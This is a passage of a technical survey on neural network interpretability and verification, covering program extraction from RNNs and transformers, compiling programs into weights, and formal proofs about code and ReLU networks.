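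The training was also much easier than most learning in nature, because the expert controller supplied the right action at every step, which kept the delay between each error and its matching trace short. Atwi and colleagues used the output weights as feedback weights, and acknowledge that they know of no mechanism in a real neural culture that would deliver a separate signal to each neuron.

### Children who infer rules

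E-prop describes gradual changes in connections, but people sometimes learn a rule from a few examples, as in Rule and colleagues' list experiments. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) studied this in 141 children aged 3 to 13. Most were Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, and the others lived in the United States.

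In the first experiment, 97 children watched someone put coloured balls into bins and then continued the sequence without feedback. In the simplest pattern, a red ball went on the left, then a blue ball on the right, and so on. The children saw only four steps. To test whether their responses followed a rule, the researchers hid one action at a time and had several models predict it from the rest of the child's sequence. One model searched for short programs built from general operations such as "repeat", "reverse" and "count". The other models used only how often each action occurred, or which actions tended to follow the previous one or two.

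The program model made the best predictions for 95 of the 97 children. Among the 57 who had not yet mastered counting, it predicted 90% of the hidden actions. It also outperformed the other models among the 21 children who had never been to school.

A child could continue a repeating sequence by imitation, so a second experiment asked 43 Tsimane' children aged 7 to 12 to transfer patterns to new shapes and longer rows. Some patterns mirrored themselves (ABBA) or grew (ABBCCC) instead of repeating. The children gave exactly one of the expected answers in 45% of cases, and their other answers were on average fewer than two changes away from one. They did worst at remaking ABBA with new shapes, often alternating the shapes instead.

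These results are good evidence that the children learned abstract rules, but weaker evidence that they searched through programs, because the rival models were at a disadvantage. Each had to learn from the rest of one short sequence, which Pitt and colleagues admit gives such models little to work with. None of the rivals was a neural network, and one that had already learned many patterns might have done well. The researchers don't claim that children use the study's particular set of operations, or that learning by association is irrelevant.

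### One learner, two descriptions

A child could learn a rule as a program while the brain changes its synapses by something like e-prop, just as the hand-built adder is both a set of weights and a finite-state machine. Saying "this child has inferred that the colours alternate" describes what the child has learned, while e-prop describes how connections might change, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would call an account of implementation.

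The difference in speed is harder to explain. E-prop needs many trials, while the children saw four steps. Slow changes over years may produce a network that can work out a new pattern within seconds through its activity, with little change to its weights. Or evolution may have tuned the learning signals. Bellec and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that well-chosen signals could let e-prop learn from a few trials or even one.

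That makes the two accounts compatible, but it doesn't confirm either. A more direct test would be to train a network with a plausible learning rule on many kinds of pattern, then show it four steps of a new pattern and see whether it continues the way the children did, with the same mistakes.

### Whether brain-like learning makes a network easier to read

A learning rule can be simple and local and still produce weights that nobody understands. In the robot experiment, e-prop's updates were almost parallel to BPTT's, so there is little reason to expect e-prop to produce a more readable network. Neither rule favors units with a meaning that a person could name.

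E-prop makes a weight's history easier to follow. Someone who recorded the traces and learning signals could tell when each change happened and which error caused it. In the two-unit example, the whole change in w came from the input at step 1 and the error at step 2. This is closer to Lipton's algorithmic transparency, which concerns the learning method, than to an explanation of what the trained network does.

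Sometimes the learning signal also gives a clue to a neuron's function. In the version of the rodent task with random feedback weights, the difference between a neuron's two feedback weights determined whether the neuron came to respond more to left or right cues. A reader who knew these weights could guess what many neurons did. But this worked for a network with two possible answers, and a language model has tens of thousands of next tokens to choose from.

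Atwi and colleagues also found that their network became sparser during training, which might make it easier to read, as weight sparsity does for transformers. After training, 37% of the connections had vanished and the strongest 10% held 47% of the total weight. However, they also required each neuron to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, and set a weight to zero whenever an update would have reversed its sign. That constraint could produce much of the sparsity under any learning rule.

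Spiking neurons also give a reader more to keep track of, such as the timing of each spike and the slow changes in each neuron's threshold. Brains presumably learn by rules that brains can carry out, and they are hard to read too. Pitt and colleagues found their programs by studying what children did with balls and blocks, rather than by studying neurons.

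## Extracting a program from a trained network

Pitt and colleagues could only watch what the children did. With an artificial network, researchers can also record every hidden state and read every weight, so they may be able to extract a program from the mechanism itself. They first tried this with RNNs, and the programs they extracted were finite-state machines.

### Finite-state machines from hidden states

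C. Lee Giles and colleagues were extracting finite-state machines from trained RNNs by 1992. Most of the early methods assumed that when an RNN has learned its task well, its hidden states form clusters, one for each state of the smallest machine that does the task (*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2020). To extract the machine, one runs the RNN on many inputs, sorts the hidden states into clusters and records which cluster each input leads to.

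The disguised adder, which stores the mixtures p and q instead of the carry and the sum bit, has four hidden states. Clustering them gives this machine:

| Cluster | Hidden state | Output | Next, if neither digit is 1 | Next, if one digit is 1 | Next, if both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | A | B | C |
| B | (0.7, 1.6) | 1 | A | B | C |
| C | (1.5, 2) | 0 | B | C | D |
| D | (2.2, 3.6) | 1 | B | C | D |

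The table adds correctly, although writing it didn't require working out what p and q mean. A and B always lead to the same places, and so do C and D. So only two situations matter for the rest of the sum, "no carry" and "carry".

Clustering mistakes produce a faulty machine. B and C are the closest pair, so looking for three clusters would probably merge them. Two zeros would then sometimes lead from the merged cluster to A and sometimes back to the merged cluster, but this kind of finite-state machine allows only one next state for each input. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), such conflicts usually occur. Longer inputs make them worse. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) cites Zeng and Smyth's finding that the clusters become unstable as the strings get longer.

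Gail Weiss and colleagues published a well-known extraction method in 2018. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses an idea from research on learning grammars. State-merging methods usually start with a separate state for every string seen so far, then merge states that seem equivalent. Merrill and Tsilivis extracted accurate automata from RNNs trained on all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of simple rules about strings of 0s and 1s, such as "no three zeros in a row". Extraction worked better when training continued after the RNN stopped making mistakes, because the extra training compressed its hidden states.

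A table of states has its own limits as an explanation, because it lists what happens in every case without giving a rule.

### From hidden states to Python

MIPS, the software that Michaud and colleagues used to recover a working adder, also looks for formulas that generate the table. It first searches for the smallest RNN that can do the task. The candidates are about 75 million combinations of hidden-state size and of width and depth for the functions f and g, ranked from simplest to most complex. The software moves up the ranking in increasingly large jumps, training five networks from different random starts for each combination it tries, until one network gets every test answer right. It then works back down to look for a simpler one. The size of the smallest network can be informative. For tasks that repeat the number from k steps ago, it had k + 1 numbers in its hidden state, just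 enough to store the current number and the k before it.

After undoing the weight symmetries as far as it can, MIPS collects the hidden states. For addition they form four clusters, so two bits are enough to label them. There are 24 ways to assign the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 to four clusters, and MIPS tries them all, because a poor choice makes the formulas longer. For example, if the first bit were the sum bit and the second recorded whether the carry and the sum bit differ, any formula involving the carry would have to include a calculation of it from both bits.

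For each labelling, MIPS has a table that gives every new bit for every combination of old bits and inputs. It can always write a new bit as a list of the cases in which it is 1, joined by "or". In binary addition, the new carry is 1 in four of the eight cases, so its list has four entries. When only the number of ones matters, MIPS also tries a formula based on their sum. With b for the old carry and c and d for the two digits, the formula for the new carry is b + c + d > 1. MIPS keeps the shortest correct formula and the labelling that gives the shortest program overall.

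The adder that MIPS printed is a Python loop over ten places. At each place, it computes the sum bit as `b ^ c ^ d` and the new carry with the formula above, then adds the sum bit to the output. Apart from the missing final carry, this is the same procedure as the hand-written adder. Trying every labelling becomes impractical as the number of bits grows, since three bits have 40,320 possible labellings and four bits have about 2 × 10¹³.

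For tasks with whole numbers, MIPS checks whether the hidden states lie on a regular grid. Suppose a network has a single hidden number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, and the network is in effect storing 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The simplification of the weights has a large effect on whether the final program is readable. Michaud and colleagues print two programs for adding up the last five numbers in a list. In one, each number moves along a row of five variables and the output is their sum. The other contains lines like this:

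```python
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
```

In one of the two extracted programs, the variables start at values such as 198 and 483. Both programs are correct Python, and they differ because of how the software processed the weights before extraction. So turning weights into code doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the result.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. In January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 of the tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The two methods worked from very different evidence. GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-number lists at a time and had three attempts, while each RNN trained on at least 40 million examples. The researchers had also removed the tasks that their RNNs couldn't learn, and they acknowledge that the benchmark can't show MIPS to be better than any language model. The more interesting advantage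 of MIPS is that it uses no human code, so it could in principle find an algorithm that nobody has written down.

### Networks without discrete states

MIPS solved binary addition but not addition in any base from 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues say that many of its failures were near misses. On a task about differences between absolute values, for instance, noise put a few wrong entries into the table. A person could guess the rule from the table, but MIPS needs a formula that fits every entry.

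Other failures are more fundamental. MIPS assumes that an RNN is a finite-state machine with few enough states to find, but an RNN can also store information as a continuous quantity. This is why MIPS failed on the tasks of finding the most common number so far. Suppose a network tracks the share of ones in a list of 0s and 1s, which can take values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5. For lists of up to 20 numbers, the coarsest grid that contains every possible share has a spacing of 1/232,792,560, far too fine to detect in a network with any noise. Rounding to a coarser grid would merge shares that the network treats differently. A program could store the share as a decimal number, but MIPS has no step for finding such variables.

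### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A transformer doesn't pass along a hidden state like an RNN's, so researchers have to extract a different kind of program. Many use RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language from 2021 whose instructions mirror the parts of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate trained transformers into a dialect called D-RASP, which has four main instructions:

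- `select` scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one.
- `aggregate` turns those scores into weights with softmax and averages a variable over the positions.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately.
- `project` converts a variable into scores for the next token.

The translation begins with two variables, token and pos, which record the token at each position and the position itself as lists containing a single 1. The transformer turns them into its internal numbers with matrices E and P. An attention head then uses its query matrix Q and key matrix K to compare position i with an earlier position s:

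score = (E token_i + P pos_i)ᵀ QᵀK (E token_s + P pos_s)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is:

token_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token_s

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each vocabulary token, and shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. It doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. The other three terms relate tokens to positions, positions to tokens, and positions to positions. Huang and colleagues follow every path through the network in this way, so that each variable still represents tokens or positions wherever possible.

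The algebra works only if the steps between these matrices are linear. Layer normalisation isn't linear, because it divides by a quantity that changes with the input. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed multiplier can replace this division with almost no effect on the outputs. They prove that if the replacement is exact, any transformer built like GPT-2 (OpenAI's language model from 2019) has a D-RASP program that behaves identically.

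At first, this program is usually useless to a reader because each layer multiplies the number of paths. With four attention heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold at every layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer transformer became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer transformer became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

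The researchers then prune the program by attaching an adjustable gate to each connection and training the gates so that as many as possible shut while the outputs stay close to the original network's. A learned constant replaces whatever a shut gate removes. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole components, then individual paths, then the separate terms in each attention score. Both programs for finding the most frequent symbol shrank to the same three lines, which average the tokens into a table of frequencies, use the frequencies as scores and pick the highest.

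Finally, the software tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with named primitives, such as `k==q` for "the two are equal". The extraction succeeds if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, where a match means that the two agree at every position scored during training. On average, the final programs matched the network on 95% of inputs. Primitives replaced only about a third of the `select` and `project` operations and a fifth of the element-wise functions, so people still had to interpret much of the rest from charts. In the program for sorting numbers, for example, one chart shows a `select` that favours the smallest number above the current one.

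### A program for copying

One of the clearest programs comes from a transformer trained to copy a list in which no number repeats. Written slightly more plainly than in the paper, it is:

```
s1 = select(k=pos, q=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(k=a1, q=token, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
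```

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, and the network has already copied 14, 23 and 6. The first line selects the position just before each position, and the second stores the token found there. The stored token for the 9 in the original list is therefore 6. The third line selects the position of that 9 because its stored token matches the current token, which is also 6. The fourth line fetches the 9, the fifth turns it into a score, and the last line predicts it. The bias in the last line favours the end marker when nothing else has a high score, so the copy stops at the right place. A special rule for the separator produces the first number.

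The program also shows when the method will fail. If the list contained 6, 9 and later 6, 2, the third line would find two matches and the fourth would blend 9 with 2. In a related task, where numbers can repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers do not, the extracted programs use more than one preceding token to find the right place.

A circuit, the kind of explanation Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse transformers, would usually be harder than the program to apply to lists of different lengths. The number to copy could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit drawn position by position would need a connection from every position. The program covers all of them with one `aggregate`.

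Another short program checks brackets that can nest up to four deep. Like the bracket-counting circuit that failed on long lists, it averages over all the text so far, but it corrects for length by comparing the shares of opening and closing brackets with the share of the single marker at the start. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the opening brackets' share is 1/2, the closing bracket's is 1/4 and the marker's is 1/4. The difference between the first two equals the marker's share, so one bracket is still open. The comparison still works in a longer text because the share of a single bracket shrinks as much as the marker's.

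### Which transformers yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a transformer will handle longer inputs than it trained on if the task has a short RASP program. If the transformer does so by running such a program, it should be possible to extract that program.

For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one transformer generalised to longer inputs, and the researchers extracted a program. No transformer generalised, and extraction failed, on the other three: copying strings with many repeated symbols, deciding whether the number of ones is even, and binary addition. The best transformer for addition was right only half the time even on the lengths it had trained on, so it contained no correct addition procedure to extract.

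For each of the eight successful tasks, the researchers also trained ten transformers that differed only in their random starting point:

| Task | Generalised to longer inputs | Yielded a program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More 0s or more 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three such problems interleaved | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
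| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated number | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Generalising and yielding a program usually occurred together, but not always. Two networks for the interleaved problem yielded programs without generalising, and three networks for the last task generalised without yielding one. The results for formal languages had more exceptions. Of 17 languages, transformers generalised on 14, and the method extracted programs for nine of those. One failure was a transformer that had perfectly learned the Tomita rule "no three zeros in a row". The method succeeded for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but failed for three. It is unlikely that only the three-deep task lacks a short program, so this failure probably results from the particular network or the assumption about layer normalisation.

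The measure of success may also favour networks that generalise. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which a network that generalises poorly may give erratic answers. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to 50. Three of them then yielded programs but the other three still didn't, which suggests that some networks do a task almost perfectly within their training range by a method too complicated for this technique to simplify.

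For some networks, program extraction starts to work only late in training. After 1,400 steps, one network trained to copy unique numbers was 99.9% accurate on training lengths but 81% accurate on the longest inputs, and the extraction method failed. By the end of training, the network was about 99% accurate on the longest inputs and the method worked. Merrill and Tsilivis found a similar effect in RNNs, where training beyond perfect accuracy made the finite-state machine easier to extract.

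### A transformer built for extraction

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the transformer's design to make programs easier to extract from it. In their Discrete Transformer, every number in the residual stream is a separate variable. Each module adds a new variable without overwriting the old ones. An attention head can only copy a value from one position, and each small calculating unit normally reads two variables.

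Gradient descent can't work through hard choices such as "read variable 3", so training starts with soft ones. Each module reads a weighted mixture of variables, and lowering a setting called the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training shifts almost all the weight to one variable. The network usually learns to give good answers before these choices settle.

Zhang and colleagues then check whether each attention head always attends a fixed distance back, or always selects the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each calculating unit, they record inputs and outputs and use genetic search to find a formula that fits them. Starting from the network's output, they replace each variable with its formula until only the inputs remain.

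For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the raw program contains:

```python
V3 = ((V1 - 0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

V0 is the current bit, and V1 and V2 are both the previous bit. Most readers would not see from the raw code that it computes xor, but multiplying out and rounding gives x + y − 2xy, the arithmetic form of xor, where x and y are the two bits.

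The extracted programs were fully accurate, to two decimal places, on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Zhang and colleagues credit MIPS with 21 of the same tasks. One difference was binary addition, on which their method was 99% accurate and MIPS was 100% accurate. But their method also recovered close approximations for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average and the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle.

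Extracting a program can reveal a hidden limit. In one example, the task is to keep a running total, and the extracted code adds the latest total to the number nine places before it. All the sequences had ten inputs followed by ten outputs, so the number nine places before the latest total is the next one to add. With 11 inputs, the same code would fetch the wrong number. A reader can see this from the fixed offset of nine in the code, even if the score on lists of ten is perfect.

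The tradeoff is a less capable network. Zhang and colleagues note that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows. They tested only small networks and chose tasks whose rules their formula search could express.

### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

A program can give the same answers as a network without working the same way. Zhang and colleagues provide a good example by training two networks to simulate a spring, where x is an input at each step and y is the output. One learned the usual rule:

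y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t

They blocked the other from using the two latest outputs, and it learned:

y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}

Applying the first rule to y_{t−1} and substituting the result gives the second rule, so the two always agree, and no test of inputs and outputs could show which one a network uses. For example, if x is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, both give 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0.

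An intervention can distinguish the two rules. Suppose someone changes the stored third output from 0 to 5 just before the network computes the fourth. The first rule then gives 5 − 1 = 4, while the second still gives −1. A faithful program should predict what the network does both in normal use and after changes like this one.

The extraction methods give different amounts of evidence for faithfulness. The programs that Kasenberg and colleagues evolved to fit people's and animals' choices only have to match behaviour. MIPS builds its program from the RNN's hidden states, so the program's variables correspond to something in the network. But MIPS picks the shortest formula that fits, and the RNN may compute the same values differently. For example, a formula may use xor, which the RNN has no instruction for. The final test in MIPS also compares the program with the task's correct answers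 rather than with the RNN's outputs, although the program and the RNN agree on the test inputs when both get every answer right.

Huang and colleagues have stronger evidence, because every line that survives pruning comes from particular weights, and they compare the program with the network's answers, including its mistakes. But the method shows only that the remaining parts are sufficient. The researchers train constants to replace the missing parts while preserving the outputs, and they refit some of the functions. If a network has backup parts, as many language models do, more than one small program could match its answers. Repeated pruning runs with different settings gave the same program for 10 of 21 networks, which is reassuring for those networks, but the others may have alternative programs.

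### Compiling programs into networks

A good way to check an extraction method is to use it on a network whose program is already known, then compare the extracted program with the true one, line by line if necessary. The hand-built adder at the start is such a network, and software can produce others automatically. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, and Huang and colleagues list several attempts to recover the original programs from these transformers. Also in 2023, Jason Kim and Dani Bassett worked on programming recurrent networks directly.

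Language models can now write programs into weights too. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each set the weights of a network that plays Breakout well. The researchers then gave Astra's network, along with the game's rules and source code, to two separate agents, one running on Astra and the other on Claude Opus 5.5, and asked them to translate the network into Python. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that couldn't write a strong Breakout network itself, translated Astra's network into a program that matched it in every game state.

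How exactly a program can reproduce a network depends on how the network makes decisions. Astra gave its decision units weights of 200 to 1,000, so they always switch fully on or off, and the programs match the network even on boards that could never occur in a game. Opus 5.5 used weights of 3 and −3, and rules can reproduce its network exactly only on boards that can occur in a game.

These networks are much tidier than trained ones, however:

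| Breakout network | Share of weights set | Median size | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

An extraction method could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on trained ones. Testers could make the compiled networks harder to decode by disguising their weights, just as mixing the carry and the sum bit disguised the adder. This would test whether a method can handle weight symmetry, but the networks would still lack the superposition and useless leftovers that training can produce.

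### The distance to deployed models

The largest RNN that MIPS needed had 81 numbers in its hidden state, and 16 of the 62 tasks needed only one number. Huang and colleagues used transformers with at most four layers and 256 numbers per position, or roughly three million weights. Mistral Large 4 has more than 300,000 times as many weights. The unpruned program would grow much faster than the network. By the same rule that gave 20,000 variables for four layers, a model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer would start with about 10¹⁶⁹ variables. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all the variables, but nobody has shown that it works at anything like that scale.

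The method applies to GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most current language models don't use. Each of the small transformers also learned a single task with a known answer, so the researchers could tell a sensible program from a strange one. A language model learns grammar, facts and many procedures at once, and Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe them all.

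Huang and colleagues are more hopeful about parts of a language model. Real models contain attention heads that, like the copying program, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve the token that came after it. Language models may therefore contain short programs for particular tasks, but the team has not yet tried to extract one.

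## Proving properties of code and of weights

Huang and colleagues accept an extracted program if it matches its network on 90% of inputs. Formal verification sets a higher standard by requiring a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property on every allowed input, including untested ones.

### Two proofs for the adder

There are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to test, but proving that the Python adder is correct takes only eight cases and an induction.

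At a single place, the digits a and b and the incoming carry c have eight combinations. One has no ones, three have a single one, three have two, and one has three. In all eight, the sum bit s and the new carry c′ satisfy:

s + 2c′ = a + b + c

Now let X and Y be the numbers formed by the lowest n digits of the two inputs, and S the number formed by the n digits of output so far. The claim is that after n places:

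S + 2ⁿc = X + Y

Before the loop starts, both sides are 0, so the claim holds. At the next place, the right side grows by 2ⁿa + 2ⁿb. The left side becomes S + 2ⁿ(s + 2c′), which equals S + 2ⁿ(a + b + c), so it grows by the same amount. The claim therefore holds after every pass through the loop. The last line of the program puts the final carry in the highest place, which makes the output equal to the sum.

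Writing out the proof also shows that the program is correct only when both lists have the same length. Python's `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list, so adding 3 (written 1, 1) to 1 (written as a single 1) gives 2 instead of 4.

The hand-built network cell satisfies the same equations when its inputs are exact bits. But its carry can also be a fraction such as 0.9, so it also needs a proof that small errors don't grow. As t = a + b + c rises, the new carry stays at 0 until t reaches 1, climbs with a slope of 1 until t reaches 2, and then stays at 1. Because the slope never exceeds 1, an error in the old carry can't cause a larger error in the new one. The slope of the sum bit stays between -1 and 1, so the same limit applies to its error.

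That is enough only if no new errors appear. If storing the carry adds an error of up to 0.001 at each place, the total could reach one half after 500 places. Rounding the carry at every place, as in the sturdier adder, prevents the errors from accumulating.

The disguised cell, which stores the mixtures p and q, is harder to verify. Suppose a verifier keeps separate error limits for p and q. An error e in the carry can change the next p by up to 0.8e and the next q by up to 1.6e. The carry is 1.6p − 0.7q, so the verifier has to allow for an error of:

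1.6 × 0.8e + 0.7 × 1.6e = 2.4e

After ten places, its limit is about 6,300 times the original error, although the real error hasn't grown. Someone who knows which combination of p and q is the carry can avoid this by tracking that combination directly.

### Invariants and Rice's theorem

Programmers call a statement like S + 2ⁿc = X + Y a loop invariant, because it is true before the loop and after every pass. Some loops also need a proof that they stop. In Euclid's method, for example, the invariant is that the greatest common divisor of the pair stays the same. The loop must stop because b is a whole number that shrinks on every pass but never falls below 0.

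Finding an invariant is usually harder than checking one, and no method can find one for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose an algorithm could recognise every correct adder. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then adds two numbers correctly. The new program is a correct adder exactly when P stops, so the algorithm could be used to tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that this is impossible.

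Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove a particular program correct, especially one written with a proof in mind. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, including work on tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly.

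Language models may reduce this effort by suggesting invariants, since a checker can reject the bad ones. *ConVer* (2026) reports that a system using Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 7 of 11 test programs with loops or recursion. On 24 harder programs, the best of three models raised the success rate of an existing checker from 42% to 62%. The programs were all small, and all three models failed on four that needed complicated invariants across several functions.

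### Networks as linear pieces

An algorithm can always determine whether some allowed input to a ReLU network without loops produces a forbidden output, but it may take far too long. Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle here, because the network always stops after a fixed number of steps.

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either off (giving 0) or on. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so its output is a linear function of its input. The network therefore divides the input space into pieces and is linear on each one. The three inner units of the hand-built adder have eight combinations of on and off, but only four can occur, with changes at t = 0, 1 and 2. Linear programming, a standard method, can quickly search one piece for a forbidden output, but there may be too many pieces to search one by one. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks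 that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, has 300 ReLU units per network and so up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone who is given the right pattern can check it quickly, but finding it is as hard as a large family of other problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can check this clause:

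relu(y − x − z)

One small formula gives 1 if a clause fails and 0 if it holds. Another, relu(x) − relu(2x − 1), is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network can add up the first formula over all the clauses and the second over all the variables, and its output can reach 0 only if the clauses have a solution. A few lines of Python can check the same clauses, and finding out whether any input makes the code return "true" is just as hard, so this kind of hardness doesn't come from using a network.

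Verifiers usually pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once instead of listing every pattern. Many use a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus several directions, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. Unlike separate limits on each value, a zonotope can represent two errors as having the same cause. For example, if an error e in the disguised cell's carry changes only the sum bit, p changes by 0.7e and q by 1.6e. Their effects on the next carry then cancel, since 1.6 × 0.7e − 0.7 × 1.6e = 0.

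When a unit might be on or off, the verifier covers both cases with a set slightly larger than the true one. If even this larger set contains no forbidden output, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier can split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case and try again. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, meaning they may fail to prove a true claim, although any proof they find is valid.

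### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on 30 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 claims in the main track, by either a proof or a counterexample. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Weights in each | Claims settled |
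|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT problems written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The largest network in the table had only 18 claims, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The vision transformers have more complicated operations, and their proposers removed the claims that a basic method could easily prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims. That result needs checking, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems and this set contains few false claims that could expose a faulty tool.

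A correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many verifiers use exact real numbers while computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that an example very close to a limit can therefore change from valid to invalid depending on how the software runs the network.

Most of the image claims also cover very little, only that no small change to one particular picture will change its label. In the transformer problems, each colour value can change by at most 1/255. Such a claim doesn't cover other pictures, or even whether the original label is right. It is convenient because nobody has to define a cat in terms of pixels to state it.

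Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box would have to try them all in the worst case. Verifying a more structured set of inputs can help, but that structure may not match the structure of the language. One competition problem uses small classifiers that take each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The winner settled all 1,080 claims and found counterexamples to 662 of them, but each counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any real sentence.

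Researchers can also verify part of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed limits on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 (124 million weights) when the input changes slightly. The tests used only five samples, and limits on early attention do not guarantee what the model will write.

### The difficulty of finding explanations

Knowing which parts of a network matter might help a verifier that can't search every piece of it, but finding those parts can be just as hard. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that many versions of this search, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are intractable in the worst case. Many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

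They also found easier versions. Suppose the full network produces the behaviour and an empty one doesn't. If someone adds 1,000 units in a fixed order, at some point one more unit must make the behaviour appear. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about ten tests. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary units, but it produces the behaviour and includes at least one unit whose removal would make the behaviour disappear.

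Worst-case results also don't establish how hard it is to explain the networks people actually train. Four tools solved all 100 of the competition's 3-SAT networks, even though 3-SAT is hard in the worst case. A hardness theorem therefore can't predict whether a method will work on a particular network. These networks had at most 100 variables, so the result isn't evidence that large networks are easy.

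### Shorter proofs from better explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about its behavior on all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has a single attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

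The researchers wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy over all 17 million possible lists. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations its program needs.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention rule | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with linked quantities treated separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

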